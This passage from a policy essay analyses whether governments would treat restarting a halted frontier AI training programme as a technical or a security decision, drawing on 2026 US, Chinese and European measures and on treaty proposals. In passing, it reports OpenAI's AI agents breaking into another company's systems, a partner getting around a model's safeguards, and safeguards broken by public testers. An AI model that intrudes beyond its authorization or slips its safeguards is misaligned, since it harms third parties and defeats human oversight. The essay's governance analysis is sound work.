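- timing and order: choosing when training restarts and which developers go first
- military projects: deciding whether armed forces and intelligence agencies must follow the same rules

Measurement and verification mainly produce findings, but the other parts require decisions that no test result can settle. Suppose testers put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent if training restarts now and 1 percent if it restarts in a year. Restarting now brings an extra year of benefits from better AI but adds one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be less than 100 times as bad as a year's benefits are good. A government that puts this ratio at 50 would restart and one that puts it at 200 would wait, even though both accept the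 testers' estimates.

The order in which developers restart matters because a short delay could leave one state well behind. If AI capabilities doubled every six months once training resumed, a developer that restarted three months before an equally capable rival would be about 40 percent ahead when the rival restarted.

Even if governments regarded all of this as technical, they might not let an international body decide it. In March 2019, China, the United States and most other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner after two crashes in five months. Regulators treated its return as a problem of software, sensors and pilot training, but each decided for its own airspace. The American regulator cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and the European one in January 2021. The Chinese regulator waited until December 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until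 January 2023. Countries could accept different dates because an airliner that flies in one country doesn't endanger another country's military position, but governments ending an AI halt would care much more about each other's dates.

### How Washington stopped and released two models

The closest precedent for a government restart decision concerns the use of AI models rather than their training. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released that week. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that a business partner, identified by CNN as Amazon, said it had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave it the hacking abilities of the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and similar ones worked on other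 public models. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the two models, so the company switched them off for every customer.

The government then allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to selected American organizations from 28 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

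In this case a company supplied the technical finding, and the government decided how much risk to accept, when access could resume and who would get it first. Neither side disclosed the risks that Anthropic had to address. If governments handled an AI halt the same way, an international panel would have little to do except supply evidence. But the controls lasted only 18 days and affected one company. The Commerce Department, which lifted them, also deals with trade as well as security.

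The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. OpenAI did so, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

### Secret tests and an intelligence chief

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on testing advanced models before their release. His advisers disagreed about how far it should go. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly cancelled a signing ceremony in late May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks campaigned against a nearly identical draft. The final order makes the tests voluntary and rules out any mandatory licence or approval.

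The order still puts security agencies in charge of the tests. They must develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the order gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency that sets technical standards, only a consulting role.

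Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The White House still had not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

This secrecy suggests that governments may not freely share even measurement, which looks like the most technical part of a restart. If the American tests stayed secret, international experts would have to accept the NSA's results without seeing how it got them, or develop their own tests. The secrecy is understandable, because a good test of hacking ability may reveal which attacks a government knows about and which of its systems are vulnerable. Tests of whether a model obeys instructions or tries to escape its developer's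 control reveal less of this information and should be easier to share.

Earlier drafts of the order gave the government 90 days of early access to new models. Sacks welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could comply without delaying a release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes his post: "In the AI race, every day counts." A government that listens to such advice would find it hard to let foreign experts postpone a restart by several months.

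In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. (Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence.") Clayton's post suggests that AI has become a matter for the intelligence services, but the force's other leaders come from elsewhere in government. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reprints Trump's announcement, which lists three of them: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the head of the federal personnel office. The force is also supposed to talk to consumers and religious organizations. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who used to regulate financial markets.

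Clayton's comments about the job are more revealing than his title. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports him saying that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who thinks this way would judge a restart date partly by how much it would help China.

Names can mislead in the same way. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias, but the institute stayed in the science ministry. That June, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that suggests technical work and commerce. Lutnick said at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation. The NSA's role in the executive order is better evidence than either name because it determines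 who does the work.

The four signs of security treatment discussed in the previous section give a mixed result for the United States.

| Sign | Evidence of security treatment | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Which ministry leads | The intelligence director leads the AI force and the NSA director decides which models need review | The Treasury speaks for the dialogue with China, and the Commerce Department lifted the June controls |
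| Classification | The benchmark is secret and the framework is unpublished | Companies publish many of their own test results |
| Exemption from civilian law | Export controls stopped two commercial models | The executive order rules out mandatory approval |
| Refusal of outside review | The government rejects international control of AI | It plans to exchange testing methods with China, and companies have agreed to outside auditors |

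Most of the evidence that a restart would not be treated as a security matter comes from cases in which the government left companies alone. When it did intervene, it used security agencies or security laws. A government that had agreed to a halt would already have intervened far more deeply than in these cases.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American officials rejected international authority over AI before any of these measures. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada's prime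 minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk". Canada has strong AI researchers but far fewer frontier developers than the United States, so the disagreement fits the expectation that sovereignty costs are higher for states that could do more alone.

The United States and China nevertheless agreed in September 2026 to set up what Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", along with a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

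The warning channel is weak evidence that governments regard AI as a security matter. Nuclear rivals have hotlines, but countries also warn each other about diseases and reactor accidents, which they usually treat as technical. The plan to compare testing methods is more informative because it suggests that even rivals may share part of the measuring, though each would still run its own tests and decide what to do about the results.

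Bessent also said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower statement about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both understandings concern how armed forces use AI systems, and neither limits the systems a military may train. No outside body checks either understanding.

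China's position is harder to classify. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump their countries should guard against the "safety risks" of AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) attributes almost the same sentence to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, but with "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who uses it doesn't have to choose between them.

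China has been friendlier to international institutions than the United States has. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and it has supported a leading role for the UN. But a government gives up little by supporting a forum that cannot bind it. Xi's call last summer for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" would suit national as well as international control. Chinese leaders have not proposed letting foreign experts decide when a Chinese company may train a model.

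The two governments are also still competing over the chips that a restart would require. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. If such restrictions remained during a halt, China would have reason to distrust any restart date that Washington favored.

### Security exemptions in European rules

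The European Union's AI Act shows that a technical regulator can hold real power over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test models, and if it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond.

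These powers are most effective over models that companies sell in Europe. A developer could train a model in Texas and keep it off the European market. The Act also does not affect member states' responsibility for national security, and it exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A system that also has civilian uses remains covered. France was among the governments that pressed for a broad exemption. Almost seventy years earlier, it had also wanted to keep its weapons programme out of Euratom.

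The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty excludes national defence and lets each party exempt activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. European governments have therefore accepted outside authority over commercial AI but kept control of defence, although few of them had a frontier developer to give up authority over.

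### Restarts that companies decided themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own training in 2026 and decided for themselves when to restart. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, explained that the company had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume once confident that additional safeguards were in place.

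These decisions show that engineers can stop a large training programme, change the safeguards and start it again without involving diplomats. They are much weaker evidence about a halt between states. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, and when it restarts, it only begins to catch up. It doesn't have to check whether anyone else kept a promise. When an international halt ended, several rivals would be free to restart at the same time, after months or years of worrying that the others were cheating.

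The companies may also have been free to decide for lack of law, rather than because officials judged restarts to be technical. The June executive order had ruled out mandatory approval, so American officials had no general licensing power to forbid a training run. They found another legal basis for acting when they became worried enough about Anthropic's models.

Companies use security categories too. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest on its scale. Under the company's 2025 safety framework, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards at this level even during development, so the classification affects training as well as release. But OpenAI is judging its own product, and a government could accept its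 test results and still disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI has also proposed that a safety case should precede its largest reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms submit them to a national regulator for assessment. If AI developers did the same during a halt, engineers would prepare the restart, and a good safety case would make it much clearer what was still in dispute. The treaty would still have to name somebody with the power to reject a safety case.

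The accord that Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September 2026 brings in outside auditors but gives them little power. It is voluntary, and the vice president presented it as an alternative to regulating the companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of its models, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A committee of its board will review its compliance. None of these steps lets an auditor stop a training run or approve a restart.

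### A UN panel that can only report

The UN already has a body that could advise on a restart. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters.

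The panel can't inspect data centres or issue orders, so it formally imposes almost no sovereignty cost. The United States opposed it anyway, and its delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour.

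American officials may have objected because they expected the expert body's reports to create pressure for regulation, or because they didn't want the reports to come from the UN. As with the amended health regulations, legal effect doesn't explain the objection. In either case, limiting an expert body's mandate would not be enough to win American support. Washington seems more comfortable with bodies it runs itself or sets up with a few chosen partners. In late 2024, for example, the American and British AI institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

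Excluding military matters seems to have been much less controversial. The AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty both exclude them in some form, and governments with very different views of AI regulation have accepted this.

### Who would probably hold each part

If the United States, China and other states had agreed to a halt, they would probably divide the decision to end it as follows.

| Part | Likely holder | Confidence |
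|---|---|---|
| Measuring capabilities and safeguards | National agencies and a joint expert panel, with the most sensitive tests kept secret | Fairly high |
| Checking that rivals complied | International inspectors and national intelligence agencies, with governments judging the evidence | Moderate |
| Setting acceptable risk | Governments, after expert advice | High |
| Choosing when and in what order developers restart | Governments of the states with frontier developers | High |
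| Handling military projects | Each government alone, or rivals in direct talks | Very high |

Governments would share some of the measurement because none could be sure that its own scientists had found every danger. A safeguard that failed in one country could harm people in every country. The experts would probably receive more information about safeguards than about hacking or weapons.

Checking compliance is the least certain part. States have often accepted inspectors in arms control, but the incident channel agreed in 2026 depends on each government to report its own problems, and neither side has agreed to let the other inspect a data centre. If inspections revealed too much, governments might rely on satellites, records of chip sales and spies instead, and an international body would have little to add.

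Avoiding blame might be one good reason for leaders to let experts set the acceptable risk. Governments that gave control of interest rates to independent central banks no longer had to defend every unpopular increase. A president who allowed a restart that ended in disaster, or who delayed one while a rival pulled ahead, might well wish someone else had made the decision. But a leader can get much of this protection by following published expert advice while keeping the right to reject it. The advice would also make a reckless decision harder to defend.

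The race example is the strongest argument for delegating the timing of a restart, since governments that greatly feared a race might let a trusted body control the date. They would then probably negotiate the order of restart in advance and give the experts a narrow test to apply, because experts who could choose freely would be deciding which country gained most.

Governments would be least willing to compromise over military projects, but a halt might not survive if it exempted those projects entirely. A military could train a frontier model on much the same chips as a company, and a rival would have no reason to care which of them had trained it. A halt would probably cover military training formally, while governments refused to let experts decide when that training could resume. If the treaty put all five parts to a single vote, this reluctance could spread to the other parts, and governments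 would treat even the test results as material for a security negotiation.

### What would change this prediction

Most of this evidence comes from governments that have not agreed to a halt, and the American evidence comes largely from one administration that opposes international regulation. Governments that had signed a halt would already have accepted much more outside scrutiny, so they might trust experts more than governments do now. But they would probably have signed because they thought AI extremely dangerous, which would make them more likely to treat a restart as a security decision. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger.

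American politics could also affect whether a restart is treated as a security or a technical matter. Global Times reported that the Republican Party suffered setbacks in the November 2026 elections. Later that month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress passed a law that gave a civilian agency the power to approve large training runs, a restart would more closely resemble the 737 MAX's return to service. Such a law would be evidence that the United States treated the decision as technical, but not that it had delegated the decision internationally, because the agency would still be American.

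Several developments in the near future could provide better evidence:

- **The Super Intelligence Force's report.** Clayton has said that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and recommend what role the government should play. If the period began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. A recommendation for an independent technical regulator would weaken the prediction.
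- **Access to the secret tests.** If the NSA let foreign experts run its benchmark, measurement would be more open than the record so far suggests. If Washington stopped comparing tests even with Britain, the table above would be too optimistic about shared measurement.
- **The auditors' powers.** A company might give its auditor the right to block a training run, and the government might then leave the auditor's decision alone even when it wanted the run to proceed.
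- **The US–China dialogue.** The two governments could agree on a small AI restriction that ended automatically on an expert finding, as the sanctions on Iran did in 2016. Even a minor example would show that they would accept this arrangement for AI.

The strongest evidence against the prediction would be a government with frontier developers obeying an expert ruling it disliked. If international experts told the United States or China to wait another six months before restarting training, and it waited even though its own agencies thought training was safe, that would show that governments are willing to treat at least the timing of a restart as a technical decision. Compliance with a ruling that both governments already agreed with would be very weak evidence.

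## Ways to use expert findings while states keep the last word

A government that won't let foreign experts decide when halted AI training restarts may still want their findings to count for more than advice. Treaty drafters can arrange this in several ways. Each removes some of the sovereignty cost but gives a rival another reason to doubt that the halt will hold.

| Device | Sovereignty cost it lowers | How it weakens the commitment |
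|---|---|---|
| Experts report findings and governments decide | No outsider gives the government an order | Any government can restart against the evidence |
| Default rule | Governments acting together can reject the experts' conclusion | A state that dislikes the conclusion only has to win enough votes |
| Tests that states fix in advance | Experts have little discretion, so governments know what they are accepting | Developers can aim at the tests, which may measure the wrong thing |
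| Short renewable mandates | A later government can let the experts' authority lapse | A state can refuse renewal just before an unwelcome report |
| Withdrawal with notice | A government can escape a decision it finds intolerable | Rivals have to prepare for it to leave |
| Vetoes | Other states can't outvote the government | One state can block what all the others want |
| National regulators acting on shared findings | Orders come from the country's own officials under its own law | Regulators can draw different conclusions from the same report |

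### Problems with the details

Separating findings from decisions works only if governments believe the findings. Martin and Kelly (2026) are optimistic about this. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. But even if two rival states trust an audit, each can still restart development.

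Fixed tests reduce that freedom, because states agree beforehand on which result will end the halt. They did this for Iran in 2015, when they tied sanctions relief to an inspectors' report. It is harder to choose a test that will still be informative after developers have spent years trying to pass it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke describes an attempt to show that an AI system could resist misuse, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made the first test its condition for restarting, training could have resumed because of a safeguard that the public soon broke. States could let experts replace a broken test, but that would restore some of the discretion that fixed tests are meant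 to remove.

The effect of a short mandate depends on how it is renewed. If every member has to agree to renew it, any one of them can end the experts' authority, much as Russia used its veto to end the joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. Drafters could instead let the mandate continue unless a majority votes to end it, but it could then last indefinitely.

Notice periods raise a similar problem. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended the announcement one day before it took effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed it had only one day of notice left. Many members have never accepted this claim. An AI treaty could prevent this by restarting the full notice period whenever a state revives a suspended withdrawal.

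The length of the notice period is harder to decide. Finke recommends four months because the fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about that time, and members should be able to leave before an outsider overtakes them. Four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements for which he cites data. A longer period would reassure a rival more, but it would also delay a government that had just discovered someone else's secret training run.

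A veto becomes more likely as more members join. If each member independently has a 10 percent chance of blocking a decision, a two-member group will block it 19 percent of the time and a ten-member group 65 percent of the time. This makes a halt very durable if members can veto restarting the halted activity, but if they can veto continuing the halt, any one of them can end it.

National regulators avoid most of these problems because no foreigner has formal power over them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed part of such a system for the United States in an essay on 30 November 2026. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wants Congress to require tests by the government or by licensed independent organizations, and to let a regulator block the release of models that are too dangerous. He also announced that Anthropic would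 delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and longer if its progress on security was unsatisfactory.

If China had a similar regulator and both regulators received the same expert report, neither government would have to obey the other's officials. But each regulator would know that its own companies could lose their position if it delayed. A treaty could require both to wait 90 days after a report before approving anything. National officials would still make the decision, and the slower regulator would have time to object.

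### Why a middle arrangement can win

The race example can show why governments might accept a default rule when they would refuse both final authority and an advisory panel. In this example, again with invented numbers, two equal rivals each expect 2.0 if they race.

| Arrangement | Payoff before sovereignty cost | Sovereignty cost | Net payoff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Refuse |
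| Default rule | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | Accept |
| Advisory panel | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | Refuse |

Giving an international technical body final authority does the most to prevent a race, but it requires states to give up too much sovereignty. States give up little sovereignty by joining the panel, but joining isn't worthwhile because the panel does so little to prevent a race.

The payoffs make more sense if they depend on the chance that each arrangement prevents a race. Suppose each state gets 3.0 if there is no race, and that final authority always prevents one, the default rule does so 70 percent of the time and the panel 10 percent of the time. When an arrangement fails, the states race anyway. This produces the payoffs in the table. A state accepts an arrangement if

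*p*(3 − *R*) > *K*

where *p* is the chance of preventing the race, *R* is what the state expects from racing, and *K* is the sovereignty cost. With *R* at 2.0, this simply means that *p* must be greater than *K*.

Fairly small changes can reverse the result.

| Change | Final authority | Default rule | Advisory panel | Racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Default rule |
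| Sovereignty cost of final authority falls to 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Final authority |
| Sovereignty cost of the default rule rises to 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Racing |
| Default rule prevents only 40% of races | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Racing |
| Advisory panel prevents 50% of races | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | Advisory panel |
| Racing is worth nothing | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 | Final authority |

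The second row could describe experts whom both governments have come to trust over several years. The fifth could describe a panel whose public reports make it politically very difficult to restart early. Drafters control some of these values. If they allow a smaller number of states to reject the experts' conclusion, they lower the sovereignty cost of the default rule but probably also make the rule less likely to prevent a race.

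In the last row, racing is so destructive that governments prefer the most reliable arrangement, even at a high sovereignty cost. This assumes the cost stays the same. A government that fears AI this much may also fear a wrong ruling more, which would raise *K* and could cancel the effect.

The default rule also helps when one state is slightly ahead. With these costs, a state accepts the rule if its chance of winning the race is below about 57 percent, compared with 45 percent under final authority. A leader with a 60 percent chance would still refuse, because it expects 2.4 from racing and only about 2.3 from the agreement.

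### Whether to begin with soft law

Governments could also start with promises that don't bind them. In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an international AI organization that would begin fairly informally and rely on soft law. Abbott and Snidal had already argued that soft law is a workable choice in its own right because it is easier to agree on, infringes less on sovereignty, and helps governments cope with uncertainty and compromise.

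Soft law sometimes also leads to hard law. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research on the ozone layer but required no cuts in emissions. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later.

*Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's short account of its draft treaty on superintelligence, suggests a similar path for AI. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, warn each other about major training runs and test ways of checking compliance, before negotiating binding limits. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, although neither has committed to the later ones.

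Finke thinks AI develops too quickly for states to copy the ozone treaties exactly. He would impose the training limit at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing it. That seems sensible, since an early promise to do research wouldn't stop anybody from building a dangerous system in the meantime.

Shaffer and Pollack accept that soft and hard law can support each other when powerful states agree. But they expect that when those states disagree over who gains, governments will use one set of rules to undermine another and take each issue to whichever organization favours them. Hard law then becomes less predictable, and soft law loses its flexibility because negotiators who expect a text to have consequences bargain over it as they would over a treaty. In July 1995, for example, six months after the World Trade Organization's rules gave Codex food standards legal weight, the Codex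 commission approved limits for hormones in beef by only 33 votes to 29.

Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The United States relied on trade rules that require scientific evidence for restrictions. The EU supported a newer biosafety treaty that leaves more room for precaution. In 2006, a WTO panel declined to apply that treaty because some WTO members, including the United States, had not joined it.

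AI safety tests could split into rival standards in the same way. An organization backed by China might declare one test sufficient for a restart while a US-led group preferred another, and each test might suit its sponsor's developers. Starting informally would then leave governments defending two competing standards.

Meyer (2008), in *Soft Law As Delegation*, gives another reason for choosing soft law. A state faces a smaller penalty for departing from a non-binding rule, so one with a strong interest in the subject can try a different rule and hope that others follow. In effect, the other states have delegated to those that care most about the rule the power to revise it. This avoids negotiations in which any government can block a useful change, but it also makes states somewhat less equal.

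Meyer's argument works less well for restarting AI training. The United States might resume training under strict new safeguards and invite China to do the same. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, distinguish this kind of violation, which is meant to change what other states do, from cheating, which benefits a state only if the others keep complying. The Chinese government would see a larger American training run in either case and might not wait to find out which kind of violation it was. Soft law in Meyer's sense is therefore better suited to testing methods, which one state can improve without threatening another, than to setting the date of a restart.

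Guzman and Meyer also argue that hard law can destroy too much value when states break it, because sanctions and lost reputation hurt the violator without giving the other side an equal benefit. Suppose each violation destroys 3 units of value. Under soft law, states violate the agreement 30 percent of the time and the penalties for each violation destroy 1 more unit, so the expected loss is 1.2. Under hard law, they violate it 20 percent of the time but the penalties destroy 4 more units, so the expected loss is 1.4 and soft law is better. If each violation destroys 30 units, however, the expected loss is 9.3 under soft law and 6.8 under hard law. This reasoning favours soft law for minor matters, but it would favour a binding halt if secret training could cause a disaster.

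Rivals sometimes keep promises that don't legally bind them. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. The Reagan administration told the Soviet Union that it would not seek ratification, yet both governments followed the treaty's limits for several years. This was easier because each could observe many of the other's missiles by satellite. Governments would need a comparable way to observe AI training before they relied on informal promises about it.

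### Who ends the halt in AI proposals

Many proposals set a condition for ending a halt but don't specify who decides whether it has been met. A public statement organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a moratorium above a set amount of computing, discusses a plan to keep restrictions until experts and policymakers are confident that development is safe. That wording doesn't settle what happens if experts are confident but policymakers aren't.

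The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has drafted more specific proposals, but they differ. One draft, *Article III*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a September 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposes a council of 15 states, with permanent seats but no vetoes for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council can't reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. With all 15 voting, eight states could raise the limit on training, or refuse to, even if the United States and China both disagreed.

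The institute's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, creates a council that initially includes only the United States and China and gives each a veto. The theory of sovereignty costs implies that drafters who need both countries to sign should make this change. The change is weak evidence about the countries themselves, since neither government took part in the drafting.

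The draft bans new training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of the amount that OpenAI used for GPT-4. It suggests that conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- a record over several years of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend
- an established consensus that the methods work
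- strong controls on misuse
- an internationally monitored project that develops AI cautiously

These conditions appear in the explanation rather than in the articles on training limits and amendments. Under the articles, the technical body's experts can raise the limit if neither country vetoes the change, or the two countries can agree to amend the treaty. If they deadlock, the halt continues. This would reassure a government that fears a reckless restart, but not one that wants to resume training. If American officials became convinced after ten years that training was safe, China could still block a restart for reasons unrelated to safety. They might find this worse than a ruling by independent experts, who would at least have to give technical reasons.

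The veto may also allow training to continue when it should stop. The technical body can pause an approved run if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour, but each council member can veto the body's decisions. Taken literally, this rule would let the United States cancel a pause in an American run. The drafters could fix this by exempting pauses from the veto for a few weeks, as they already do for urgent changes to the limits.

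Other parts of the draft would impose very high sovereignty costs on both countries. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, so a Chinese official could stop a medium-sized American project, and an American official could stop a Chinese one. A country that wants to leave has to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, surrender or disable every cluster larger than 16 advanced chips (16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025). If it then tried to build superintelligence, the treaty would allow the others to respond with sabotage or military force. Hathaway's reply that a state can always withdraw is therefore weak here. MIRI kept these rules in its May 2026 summary.

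Finke comes closer to the opposite default. He notes that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he reviewed specifies what would end it entirely, so negotiators have little to copy. He proposes that the agreement end after five years. Before then, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and the parties would decide whether to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Because an extension also needs agreement, continued deadlock would apparently let training resume.

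Finke rejects letting the organization alone decide on a restart, because its conditions might be too lax for some governments and too strict for others. He ranks preserving sovereignty second among his criteria, below accurately judging the risk and above clear verification and precedent. His plan would require the United States and China to give up less sovereignty than the institute's would, since neither could hold the other to the limit for long. But both would know this from the first day, and Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed limit to expire could use the waiting time to prepare for a burst of training.

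| Proposal | Who can raise the limit | Effect of deadlock | Sovereignty cost for the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | A majority of 15 states | The halt continues | High for both, because others can outvote them |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | The technical body if neither country vetoes it, or both countries by amendment | The halt continues | High for both, and highest for the one that wants to restart first |
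| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | The parties, by agreement | The halt ends after five years, or seven if they extend it | Moderate during the halt and low afterwards |

In October 2026, a group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would rely less on legal promises. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a column by members of the group, explains that states would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and phase out older chips. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, suggests a pause of about ten years.

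Once the older chips were gone, no government could restart training quickly, because it would first need new chips. Its rivals would probably notice in time to respond. Someone would still have to decide when factories could make those chips again. The United States and its allies control much of the supply chain, including the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. China would therefore face a higher sovereignty cost unless it had an equal say in that decision.

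In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. The idea has some appeal for judging acceptable risk, since experts have no special claim to decide how much danger other people should tolerate. But binding decisions by the assembly would probably take more sovereignty from the United States and China than a ruling by experts they had helped choose. An advisory assembly would take much less and could still make it harder for either government to ignore public opinion.

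Drafters could make deadlock matter less by lifting the halt gradually, as Finke also envisages. If each step tripled the computing limit, five steps would raise it from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to more than 10<sup>26</sup>. The experts' approval could take effect by default for the first two steps, when a mistake would probably do less harm, while later steps required both countries' consent. China could then not block every increase, and the experts could not permit a full restart by themselves. Both governments would also learn from the early steps how reliable the experts were. However, the steps would have to allow for better training methods. In recent years, developers have needed only about a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach the same capability. If research continued at that pace, a year of it would have roughly the same effect as one of these steps,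 even if the limit stayed the same.
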